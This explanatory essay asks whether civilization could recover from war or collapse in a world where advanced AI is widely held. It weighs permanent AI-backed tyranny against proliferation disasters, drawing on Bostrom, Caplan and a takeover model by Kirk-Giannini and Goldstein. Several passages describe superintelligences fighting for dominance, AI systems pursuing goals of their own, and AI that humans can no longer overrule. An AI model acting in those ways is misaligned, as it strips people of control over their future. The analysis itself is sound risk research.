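# Whether civilization could recover from war and disorder in a world of widely held AI

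## The question and the terms it needs

Advanced AI may end up in the hands of many states, companies and smaller groups, none strong enough to control the rest. Such a world could go wrong through war, a breakdown of government and supplies, or weapons that AI puts within many people's reach. Some of these disasters would kill everyone, but others would leave survivors. People who write about AI risk disagree about whether those survivors could rebuild, and whether they would then do any better than the people before them.

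*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from one such case. Countries are racing to build superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. The country that is behind becomes afraid and starts a war, which escalates until a large fraction of the world's nuclear weapons has been detonated over cities. Soot from the fires blocks the sun, harvests fail in the cold of this "nuclear winter", and the world's population quickly falls below one billion.

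More than seven billion people die in this case, and no later recovery can undo their deaths. The survivors' descendants could have power grids, universities and laboratories again after decades or centuries. They could also stay poor permanently, or rebuild the laboratories and use them to create a tyranny that nobody can remove. So the total harm from the war depends partly on what people do long after it ends.

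OscarD's question bears on whether a government should sabotage a rival's AI project. Sabotage may give safety researchers more time, but it may also make war more likely. Weighing these effects requires some view of how much long-term damage a severe nuclear winter would do. Talks between the United States and China on AI standards pose less of a dilemma because OscarD expects them to reduce both the risk of war and the risk from AI that does not share human goals.

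### A ladder of severity

People use "collapse" for anything from a bad recession to the end of the species. Rodriguez defines it more strictly in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* Rodriguez lists the systems modern life depends on: industrial farming, water supply, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. A system has collapsed when it produces little or none of its usual output, and civilization has collapsed when all or nearly all of these systems are down worldwide at the same time for more than six months.

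Rodriguez's definition of collapse sets a very high bar. OscarD expects Australia, New Zealand and the south of South America to suffer least in a nuclear winter. If their grids and governments held, the war would not count as a collapse, even if seven billion people had died. A slightly lower bar avoids this odd result by defining collapse as the failure of government, food, water and power systems across most of the world for more than six months. This is the middle level on a five-level scale.

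| Rung | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Regional war | Neighbouring states fight, while the rest of the world keeps its governments and supplies | Outside help for rebuilding |
| Great-power war | The strongest states fight one another directly | Working states and industry in much of the world |
| Collapse | Government, food, water and power fail across most of the world for more than six months | Anywhere from millions of people to billions |
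| Near-extinction | All but a tiny fraction of people die; the worst case that Rodriguez studies leaves 800,000 alive | Scattered groups living on old stocks, then on farming and fishing |
| Extinction | Every human dies | Nobody who could recover |

Death tolls correspond only loosely to these rungs. Rodriguez expects that if a pandemic killed half of humanity but left the roads, the power lines and the climate intact, at least some regions would keep their systems running. Four billion deaths might therefore not cause a collapse. Others, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a handbook for rebuilding civilization, think a collapse is likely at that toll or a lower one. They argue that making the world economy more efficient has made it less robust, so the loss of a few links could stop all of it.

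Reaching one rung also does not show that the next will follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that survivors would live far apart and in different conditions, so a case for extinction has to explain why every group would die out, which ruined institutions do not explain. Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes likelier than survival only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

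An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, adopts his definition, which has always included a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent endpoints, the first of which is extinction. In the second, irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacities that a viable civilization needs. In the third, permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no meaningful influence over the course of civilization and no realistic way to regain it.

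On this definition, a catastrophe's permanence matters more than its violence. A regime that kept eight billion people healthy, comfortable and forever powerless would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. OscarD's war would not be one if the survivors' descendants rebuilt and governed themselves. But permanence is hard to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failure to recover by some chosen date proves only that recovery is slow. To call a collapse irreversible, one has to explain why recovery is no longer possible.

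A catastrophic setback is a catastrophe that returns technology to the level of at least 100 years earlier. A collapse after which engineers restart the grid within a year is not a setback of this size. The distinction matters because many writers believe that humanity is now in a "time of perils", when it can destroy itself and is not yet secure. A large setback could force people to go through that period again. The philosopher William MacAskill calls the extra existential risk from repeating it "Sisyphus risk", after the king in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill forever.

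### Recovery and course correction

Recovery means regaining roughly the level of technology from before the catastrophe. Course correction means a later improvement in values, institutions or the handling of dangerous technology. Either can happen without the other. For example, a village that ploughs with oxen can adopt a fairer constitution, while a fully rebuilt industrial world can have the same rivalries and bombs as the old one, and a new race to superintelligence. In OscarD's case, survivors who recovered without correcting course would have returned to the situation just before the war.

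OscarD thinks earlier writers were too confident that democracy and good values would fare badly after a collapse. Denkenberger, commenting on OscarD's post, replied that democracy and good values might return too late. A world in disarray could be more open to a global totalitarian state, which could then make itself permanent. Or people could build general-purpose AI while worse values prevailed, and the AI could make those values permanent. Both are examples of lock-in, a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that nobody can change from within anymore.

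Sienicki and Sienicki likewise allow that a recoverable collapse can go together with permanent disempowerment. Survivors might restore power, farming and industry with the help of AI systems, then find decades later that they can neither overrule these systems nor do without them. Production would have recovered by every measure, but humans would not control the future.

A short equation keeps the parts in order. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, let E be the arrival at any of the permanent endpoints, and let Q be the probability of avoiding all of them once C has happened. Then

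P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Q requires that people survive, keep or regain enough of civilization's capacities, and keep or regain control over their future. Success in two of these does not make up for permanent failure in the third. The three outcomes are probably not independent, since the same courts, archives and engineers could matter both for rebuilding and for self-government, so estimating each chance separately and multiplying would probably give the wrong value for Q.

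Sienicki and Sienicki use the equation to warn that a high chance of recovery doesn't prove a world is safer. It may only mean that the world has many disasters of the milder kind. They put no numbers into the equation, but a made-up example shows the problem. Suppose that 10 futures in every 100 contain a catastrophe and that 2 of those 10 end in permanent loss, so Q is 80%. A new safeguard then prevents 6 of the recoverable catastrophes and 1 of the permanent ones. Three catastrophes remain, 1 of them permanent, so Q drops to about 67%, even though the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe has halved from 2 in 100 futures to 1 in 100.

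### Why the answer bears on who should hold AI

The dispute about recovery is also about how AI power is distributed. In a concentrated AI world, often called unipolar in the literature, one state, company or coalition holds decisive AI power. In a diffuse, or multipolar, AI world, many independent actors hold advanced AI and none can control the rest.

People who fear concentration worry most about the last term of the equation, the permanent losses that can happen without a catastrophe. A single holder of decisive AI power could quietly end self-government and lock in the result. If a world of diffuse AI could mostly recover from its wars and collapses, then despite the deaths it would preserve option value, the value of being able to choose later, when people know more. People who favour concentration focus on the other term. With more independent holders, more parties could start a war,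 and a proliferation disaster becomes more likely, which is mass harm that occurs because the means of causing it have spread to many actors. They also tend to expect less recovery, either because they think the worst weapons would leave no survivors or because they think survivors would face the same dangers again. To settle its case, each camp needs an estimate of how much civilization would recover after disorder.

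The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also reach this dependence, in a draft that treats the superintelligences as the contenders for power. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of being ruled by a system that shares its values. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will share those values, and people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore lean towards many systems. They also concede that humans could become the civilian casualties of long, fruitless wars among the systems, and that if such conflict is likely enough, letting one system win could be safer. They leave open what happens to the casualties' descendants. If those people could recover and govern themselves, the concession would weaken the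 argument much less.

A diffuse AI world might also not stay diffuse. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time: AT, which the leading system needs to plan and carry out an attack; DT, which a rival needs to prepare a defence; and LT, the lag by which the rival's development trails the leader's. The leader ends up alone if

AT < LT + DT.

If the lag is about 60 days, the attack time 6 days and the defence time 3 days, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and the same defence time, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

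Much therefore depends on whether a technology is offence-dominant, meaning that attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate this with software flaws. If attacker and defender can each afford to find one flaw, the defender is safe only if both happen to find the same one. With enough money to find and fix nearly all the flaws, the defender can gain the advantage. Offence-dominance threatens a diffuse AI world because it gives the leader a way to eliminate its rivals and gives the weakest members a way to do harm far out of proportion to their size.

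In late 2026 the lag is several months, at least for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it from the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a benchmark index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in computer security. Barry's October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading open model in that field, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. No company is clearly ahead at the top. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI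 shared first place on Epoch's general index. All these figures compare public releases, and Raschka cautions that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the leaders' advantage could be larger. A model half a year behind can still do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes a test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

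## The case that disorder can be undone and permanent tyranny cannot

Some people would accept a more dangerous world to keep any one group from holding decisive AI power. They reason that the survivors of a war can rebuild, while people under a worldwide tyranny that AI helps enforce might never get the chance. The best-known defenders of this view have said very little about what the survivors of disorder would do, though they have discussed at length how long such a tyranny would last.

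### Who fears tyranny more than disorder

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, said in a 2023 talk at Oxford that "perhaps we should fear the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon" (quoted in The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?*). He uses "Armageddon" to mean nuclear war, pandemics and runaway AI, and he calls the ruler of the totalitarian state the Antichrist, after the final tyrant of Christian prophecy.

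The argument does not depend on the theology. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel said that nobody could check a world state because there would be "no outside left", and compared it to an East Germany without an escape route. Thiel thinks people would accept such a state out of fear. Novelists of the early twentieth century who imagined a world dictator could not explain why people would submit, but since 1945 fear of weapons that could kill everyone has been an obvious reason. Thiel argues that a government would have to monitor every keystroke to stop anyone anywhere from building dangerous AI. Thiel adds that halting technology would end economic growth, and that people fighting over a fixed stock of wealth would turn to autocrats.

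But Thiel's stated reason for the ranking is that people neglect the danger of tyranny. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that people should be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it". This is a reason to pay more attention to tyranny, but it leaves open whether anyone would recover from Armageddon. In the same interview, Thiel says that both dangers deserve worry and imagines a world state that fails to contain AI, so that Armageddon follows anyway. The Oxford line alone makes Thiel sound much surer that disorder is the lesser evil.

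Thiel also has money at stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, finds it too convenient that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who wants to regulate his companies. The article was prompted by *The Pope and the Antichrist*, an essay Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things, which is mostly about the theology of Pope Benedict XVI and barely discusses regulation. The criticism fits Thiel's lectures better. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he described the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom as "legionnaires of the Antichrist", and counted tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions among the parts of an "Antichrist-like system". Thiel's financial interest doesn't refute his argument, but it is a good reason to look for a more careful version of it.

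In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. Caplan admits that these are guesses and gives them so that other people can say exactly where they disagree.

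Caplan's estimates allow a rough comparison that he does not make. Moving from a world that keeps all its countries to a world with one government raises the risk of tyranny by about 25 percentage points. If a thousand-year tyranny were as bad as extinction, a world government would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 25 points to offset this. Some people who fear AI think the risk of extinction is well above that. Caplan concedes that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks moderation and inaction have mostly proved right in the past, because few problems turned out to be as intolerable as people thought at the time.

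The same trade-off arises with proposals to slow AI down by putting the world's supply of AI chips under strict control. Opponents reply that whoever ran the controls would hold enormous power and might use it to make an authoritarian society permanent, especially when democracies are already weakening. Supporters cite uranium as a precedent, but uranium in bulk has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can confine it to power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, and the opponents know of no technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private. They accept milder measures, such as some export controls and customer checks, and they can object to strict control while still thinking that the risk from AI is real.

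Another argument, based on resilience, is that concentrated power is the common cause of extinction and tyranny. An animal survives the death of any one cell, and a species survives a local disaster. By analogy, no small group could dominate or destroy a civilization in which power is thinly spread. This is persuasive for armies and governments but much less so for an engineered virus, because if ten thousand people had the recipe, each of them would have the virus's full power. One proposed remedy is a very strong AI whose only job is to keep others from gaining power, but this would concentrate power again.

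None of this is evidence that people recover from disorder. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post that favours dispersed AI, lists cheap biological and cyber weapons and constant takeover attempts among the dangers of a diffuse AI world, and concludes only that such a world might be the lesser evil. It also argues that rivals might attack first if they believed one project was about to take over. This counts against treating order and disorder as alternatives, because an attempt to concentrate AI could start the war that its supporters hoped to prevent.

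### How tyrannies have ended, and what AI would change

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian states have usually fallen through war, resistance or failed succession. Caplan considers succession the most important. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their rule was very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because the leaders had changed. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping privatized farming in all but name, and Gorbachev began a mild liberalization that he lost control of. On this account, the Soviet Union might have survived if the Politburo had considered only hardliners for the top post.

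To avoid this, a regime has to know what its future leaders really think, or not need new ones. In 2008, Caplan imagined brain scans that would expose secret sceptics in the party, drugs or genetic selection to make people docile, and life extension for the leader. AI could solve the problem more directly, since an AI system does not age. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who have written on AI and lock-in, argue that a regime could record its goals digitally in great detail, keep many copies, and compare them so that errors do not build up. AI systems loyal to those goals could then run the institutions for millions of years or longer, so the regime would not need to find successors it could trust.

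Rulers have also needed other people to carry out their orders. In December 1989 Romania's army sided with the protesters, and Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, fled the capital the same day. If AI systems flew the drones, read the mail and kept the accounts, far fewer people could refuse their ruler's orders.

Revolt would become harder for a related reason. A general strike works because the state needs the strikers' labour, and a state whose factories and offices run on AI needs much less of it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a related outcome, unlikely but severe, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Replacing workers and soldiers with AI probably matters more here than surveillance, which gets most of the attention. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last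 any longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the threat to the regime came from officials who had stopped believing in it.

Those officials had usually seen the outside world and knew that people there were richer and happier. Caplan thinks this was probably the most important reason new leaders softened their regimes. A regime could close its borders, as Albania did, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas, fall behind, and eventually become weak enough for its neighbours to remove. AI might free rulers from this dilemma, because a closed country that could automate its research would have less need for foreign ideas.

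Caplan fears a world government most because it would have no neighbours and could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. A small number of totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, might be nearly as stable, since an official who travelled between them would see the same misery everywhere. So a world of widely held AI would protect against permanent tyranny only if it contained at least a few places where life was visibly better.

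Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a country with a breakthrough in AI could use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that the first mover could keep its monopoly for long enough. Caplan's reply looks half right today, since no company has an obvious monopoly. But in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a two-month lead can be enough for a fast attacker, and imitators who catch up within a year would be much too late.

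### Whether an AI-backed tyranny could still fail

By definition, a permanent tyranny cannot be undone, and neither can extinction. The argument therefore depends on how likely a tyranny supported by AI is to become permanent, compared with how likely a war or collapse is to end in permanent loss.

An AI-backed tyranny would be most fragile at the start. For some years it would still depend on people who make chips, repair power lines and train the models, and any of them could refuse. Its leadership might also split. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that when one organization holds ultimate power, the most ruthless people have the strongest reasons to fight for control of it. Such a coup would probably replace the tyrant without ending the tyranny, though a long struggle could give other people a chance to end it.

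The ruler would also have to trust the machines. Replacing soldiers with AI removes the risk of mutiny but introduces the risk that the AI has goals of its own or has learned the ruler's goals wrongly. Perfect copies of the founding instructions only partly help, because someone or something has to apply them to situations the founders never imagined, and two faithful systems could disagree about what the founders would have wanted. If the ruler lost control to the AI, the people living under the regime would still have no say over their future.

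A stagnant world government is safe from rivals but still vulnerable to shocks from outside politics, such as a new disease or a failed harvest. Caplan notes that totalitarian regimes have failed to notice some major disasters until it was too late. A regime might well fall this way after two or three hundred years. Its subjects would then face the collapse they had accepted its rule to avoid, with no functioning countries elsewhere to help them.

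The evidence on either side is thin. *Weak point in "most important century"*, an essay on the Cold Takes blog, revisits its author's earlier claim that transformative AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. It calls the original treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supported it. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, less than a fifth of Caplan's figure, using a calculation that it describes as highly simplified. History is a limited guide. The tyrannies of the last century mostly lasted for decades, but they all relied on mortal leaders and on soldiers who could change sides, and AI might remove both weaknesses. It seems reasonable to expect that an AI-backed world tyranny would far outlast any past one, but nobody has shown that it would last forever.

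### What it is worth to wait

If there is a serious chance of a tyranny that nobody can remove, the case for tolerating disorder is that it keeps choices open. Economists worked out the theory of this in the 1970s for dams and wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied irreversible decisions. A government that builds on a wild valley cannot later choose to have the wilderness, whereas if it waits a year, it can still choose either. If officials expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, they should count this learning as a benefit of waiting.

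Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. A calculation that ignores learning will therefore favour irreversible projects too often.

A small example carries the idea over to AI. Imagine two ways of arranging the world's AI power for good. One is worth 100 and the other 0, and people today have no idea which is which. Locking one in now is worth 50 on average. If people wait, they survive with probability *s* and then choose rightly with probability *c*, while extinction is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth

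100 × *s* × *c*,

which beats 50 only if *c* is greater than 0.5 / *s*.

| Chance of survival (*s*) | Waiting is better if *c* is above |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or less | Never |

With *s* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.8, waiting is worth 72. If people had waited and learned nothing, *c* would have stayed at 0.5 and waiting would have been worth 45. Learning adds 27 points, and the danger of the waiting period subtracts 5 compared with choosing immediately, for a net gain of 22. The case for tolerating disorder depends on both survival and course correction, and a very high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other. If *c* stays at 0.5, waiting is never better than choosing immediately, even if survival is certain.

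The coin toss at the start assumes a 50% chance of locking in the good arrangement, which is too high in some cases and too low in others. If people today were 80% sure which arrangement was good, locking it in would be worth 80, and with *s* at 0.9 they should wait only if *c* exceeded 0.89. But would-be tyrants choose what suits themselves. If a group that seizes control has only a 20% chance of imposing the good arrangement, letting it do so is worth 20, and resisting is better if *c* exceeds 0.22. Much of the disagreement between people who favour concentration and people who fear it is probably about this probability, which depends on who would be in charge.

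The result also depends on how bad the bad arrangement is. If its people would be healthy and comfortable but powerless, someone might value it at 40 instead of 0. Locking in at random is then worth 70, and with *s* at 0.9 the required *c* rises to about 0.63. If the bad arrangement is instead a world of terror worth −100, locking in at random is worth 0 and waiting is worth 100 × *s* × (2*c* − 1). Waiting is then better whenever *c* is above 0.5, however small *s* is, so even a 1% chance of survival would be enough. The argument therefore depends heavily on Caplan's suggestion that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". People who accept it can almost ignore the risk of extinction, but the chapter supports it with little more than a long quotation from Orwell.

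In a real diffuse AI world, *s* would have to be the chance that the species survives, that no collapse becomes permanent, and that nobody locks in a tyranny while everyone else is waiting. The chance of survival depends partly on how many people each kind of catastrophe would kill. The example also gives no weight to the deaths along the way, which a full comparison would have to count.

The main difference from the valley is that waiting among armed rivals can itself end in something irreversible. A wild valley is usually still there next year, so waiting loses little more than some income. The economists' result has limits even in its own field. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists generally recognized, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade well-being in one period for well-being in another.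 It could fail here for a similar reason, because one generation would live through the wars and a later one would get to make the better choice.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's model also assumes information arrives with time whatever the government decides about the valley. In politics, what people learn depends heavily on how they live. Caplan argues that separate governments make it easier to find out which policies work, since people can compare the results, and that a world government would remove that advantage. As long as a diffuse world stays at peace, such comparisons should raise *c*. But if a great war destroyed the best-governed countries along with their universities and archives, the survivors might know less about how to govern than their grandparents did, and *c* could fall below one half.

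## The case that widely held destructive technology ends in extinction

Keeping choices open is worth little if people are unlikely to survive long enough to make them. The best-known argument that they might not is in Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom fears that some future invention will be so destructive and so easy to use that a world of many independent actors would almost certainly devastate itself.

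### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. They cannot put a ball back after drawing it, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

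Civilization has been lucky that nuclear weapons require materials that are very hard to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so only nine states have the weapons. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. In that world, the US government might have closed every physics department, but foreign scientists would soon have rediscovered the secret. Hundreds of people would then each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

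The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no global authority can reliably settle disputes involving states' vital interests. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

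Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. "Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if humanity always survived. Bostrom also defines a stronger version that ends in existential catastrophe, but most of the paper is about the weaker one.

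Bostrom's story of easily made nuclear bombs does not end in extinction. In his more pessimistic version, factions fight with the bombs until they have destroyed the industry needed to make them and society is too poor to assemble another. An engineered germ would not have this limit, because it could keep spreading after its makers had died.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the dangers by what would cause the devastation.

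| Type | Bostrom's example | Cause of the devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives are enough |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to use destructive weapons |
| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people set it off, as in a physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" |

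Wide ownership matters most for Type 1. A weapon that makes a first strike safe for the attacker is dangerous even if only two superpowers have it, and a single laboratory could run the fatal physics experiment. Restricting AI to a few holders would therefore leave some of the dangers Bostrom describes in place, including a race in which the leading developer launches a superintelligence before it is safe because a rival might launch one first.

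Bostrom calls a technology Type 1 if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But he expects that civilization would probably end within a few years if the same team could make a germ that kills billions from a single release. Groups with the motive have existed, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

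### What Bostrom would do about it

Halting all technological development would be unrealistic, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom prefers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but this helps only if a good enough defence exists. Changing people's motives would do little against Type 1 vulnerabilities, since a single remaining attacker might be enough. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

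This leaves extremely effective policing within states and strong government above them. In Bostrom's illustration of such policing, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts an officer if the wearer does something suspicious. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, because one that refused could shelter people who would end civilization. For this danger, it would be enough for one superpower to impose the scheme on everyone else.

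This closely resembles the world state that Thiel fears. Bostrom concedes that if the wrong group captured such a government, it could be "game over for political progress", and he does not say whether the protection would be worth the risk. But he doubts that people can safely wait until the danger is visible. The surveillance would take years to build, whereas a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly off, but a later ruler could then switch it on.

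### Why deterrence weakens as actors multiply

Some people who work on AI proliferation apply this reasoning to AI itself. They expect advanced AI to make possible some very cheap weapons against which defence is hopeless. The cost of training a model of any given ability also falls quickly as algorithms improve, so a government trying to stop dangerous models from spreading must watch more people every year. The later it starts, the more intrusive and less effective its controls become.

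Deterrence can work between two superpowers because each has much to lose and would know who had attacked it. Among hundreds of armed groups, some will be terrorists who do not fear retaliation and others will misjudge their rivals. Control of materials, which works fairly well for uranium, may also fail if a weapon can be made from ordinary supplies. A government able to inspect every biology laboratory on Earth could use the same power to restrict the AI.

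On this view, someone has to get the most capable AI first, remove its dangerous abilities before release, and stay strong enough to stop anyone else from building an unrestricted version. The most likely candidates are the United States and China acting together, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Proponents think most of humanity could still live well, because AI would make prosperity so cheap that even slightly generous rulers could provide it for everyone. They admit that the rulers' values might become permanent, which is the catastrophe that people who fear concentrated power have in mind. The two sides therefore disagree about how bad permanent rule by those values would be, even if people lived comfortably, as well as about how likely extinction is.

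The argument supports a monopoly over a few dangerous capabilities more than a monopoly over politics. For instance, a legislature could control the restricted systems. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* proposes layers of authority, in which groups with the relevant knowledge, such as oncologists in cancer medicine, govern most uses of AI. States, alone or together, would handle the security of the leading models and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But whoever enforced those thresholds against unwilling countries would still need a great deal of power.

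### The arithmetic of many actors

A simple formula shows why the number of holders matters so much. Suppose that *n* actors each have a chance *p* of causing a disaster in any given year, independently of one another. The chance that *T* years pass without a disaster is

(1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

If *p* is 0.1%, the results over 50 years are:

| Independent actors | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
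| 10 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero |

A thousand actors with a destructive technology would pose the same total risk as ten only if each were a hundred times safer. Well-meaning actors can also cause disaster. If many biologists can each decide whether to publish a dangerous result, the most optimistic of them effectively decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse".

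However, the risks from real actors are correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the feared weapon is impossible, so that *p* is zero for everyone, and a 50% chance that *p* is 0.2%. The average is still 0.1%, but a thousand actors have a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with practically none under the simple formula. Correlation can also make things worse, since a flaw in an AI model that everyone uses could cause many disasters at once.

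Actors may also become more careful, but they would have to do so very fast. If *p* halved every year, a world with a thousand actors would still have only about a 14% chance of getting through 50 years, because most of the danger would come in the first few years. A first disaster might frighten governments into acting, as Bostrom expects after the loss of a few cities, but it might also lead other people to attempt the same thing.

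The formula's biggest omission is that a disaster may not cause extinction. Suppose one disaster in a hundred kills everyone and people recover from the rest. With a thousand actors, humanity would then have a 61% chance of avoiding extinction over 50 years, though it would go through about 50 disasters. If defences prevented 99% of the disasters, that chance would rise to 99.5%.

Nobody knows what fraction of the technologies that let an average person kill at least a million people could cause human extinction. Bostrom suggests that the most such a technology could kill might be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, with roughly equal probability. On that guess, one in five could cause extinction. But the equal probabilities reflect a lack of evidence, and they are no substitute for knowing how lethal real pathogens could be.

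The value of a monopoly depends heavily on this fraction and on the number of actors. Suppose an AI monopoly added 25 percentage points to the risk of a thousand-year tyranny, as Caplan's guesses imply for a world government, and one disaster in a hundred killed everyone, as assumed above. Over a thousand years, ten actors would have about a 10% chance of causing extinction, and a single actor about 1%. Replacing ten actors with a monopoly would therefore remove about 9 points of extinction risk but add 25 points of tyranny risk. With a thousand actors, extinction would be almost certain, and the monopoly would look much better. In reality *p* would change over a thousand years, but the comparison suggests that the case for concentration is weak when the alternative is a handful of careful states, and strong when it is thousands of groups with a weapon that can kill everyone.

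### Spreading defences instead

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes reducing *p* without giving anyone a monopoly. He calls this programme d/acc, where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" stands for defensive, decentralized and democratic, among other things. It would speed up technologies that let people protect themselves without relying on a central authority, such as those for cleaning indoor air, detecting outbreaks early and making software hard to break into.

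A new AI capability first appears in a few expensive models and becomes widely available later. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" and argues that society should use it to prepare, since stopping the spread for good is probably impossible. The buffer is currently short, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only three to seven months. Software companies can fix many flaws in half a year, but putting better air filters into a country's buildings would take much longer, so governments would have to start that work before the dangerous capability appeared.

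Critics of d/acc reply that a defender has to close every gap while an attacker needs only one. Releasing two pandemics at once costs far less than preparing for both. Missile defence has a similar problem, because an attacker can build more missiles or hide a bomb in a shipping container. The critics conclude that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats and attackers, while the cost of attack grows only linearly. Their examples make it plausible that attack is cheaper, but the critics give no model for the exponential growth. Some defences also cover many threats. For example, clean indoor air helps against airborne germs, including unknown ones.

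A more serious problem for d/acc is that nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Even if a good defence is possible, someone has to hold the model back until the defence is in place, so Toner's buffer depends on at least a temporary concentration of AI. The critics accept that better defences make it safe to release more capable models. The remaining dispute is over whether some weapon has no affordable defence. The critics often name mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, as a candidate. If such a weapon exists and AI can design it, holding models back for a few months would not be enough.

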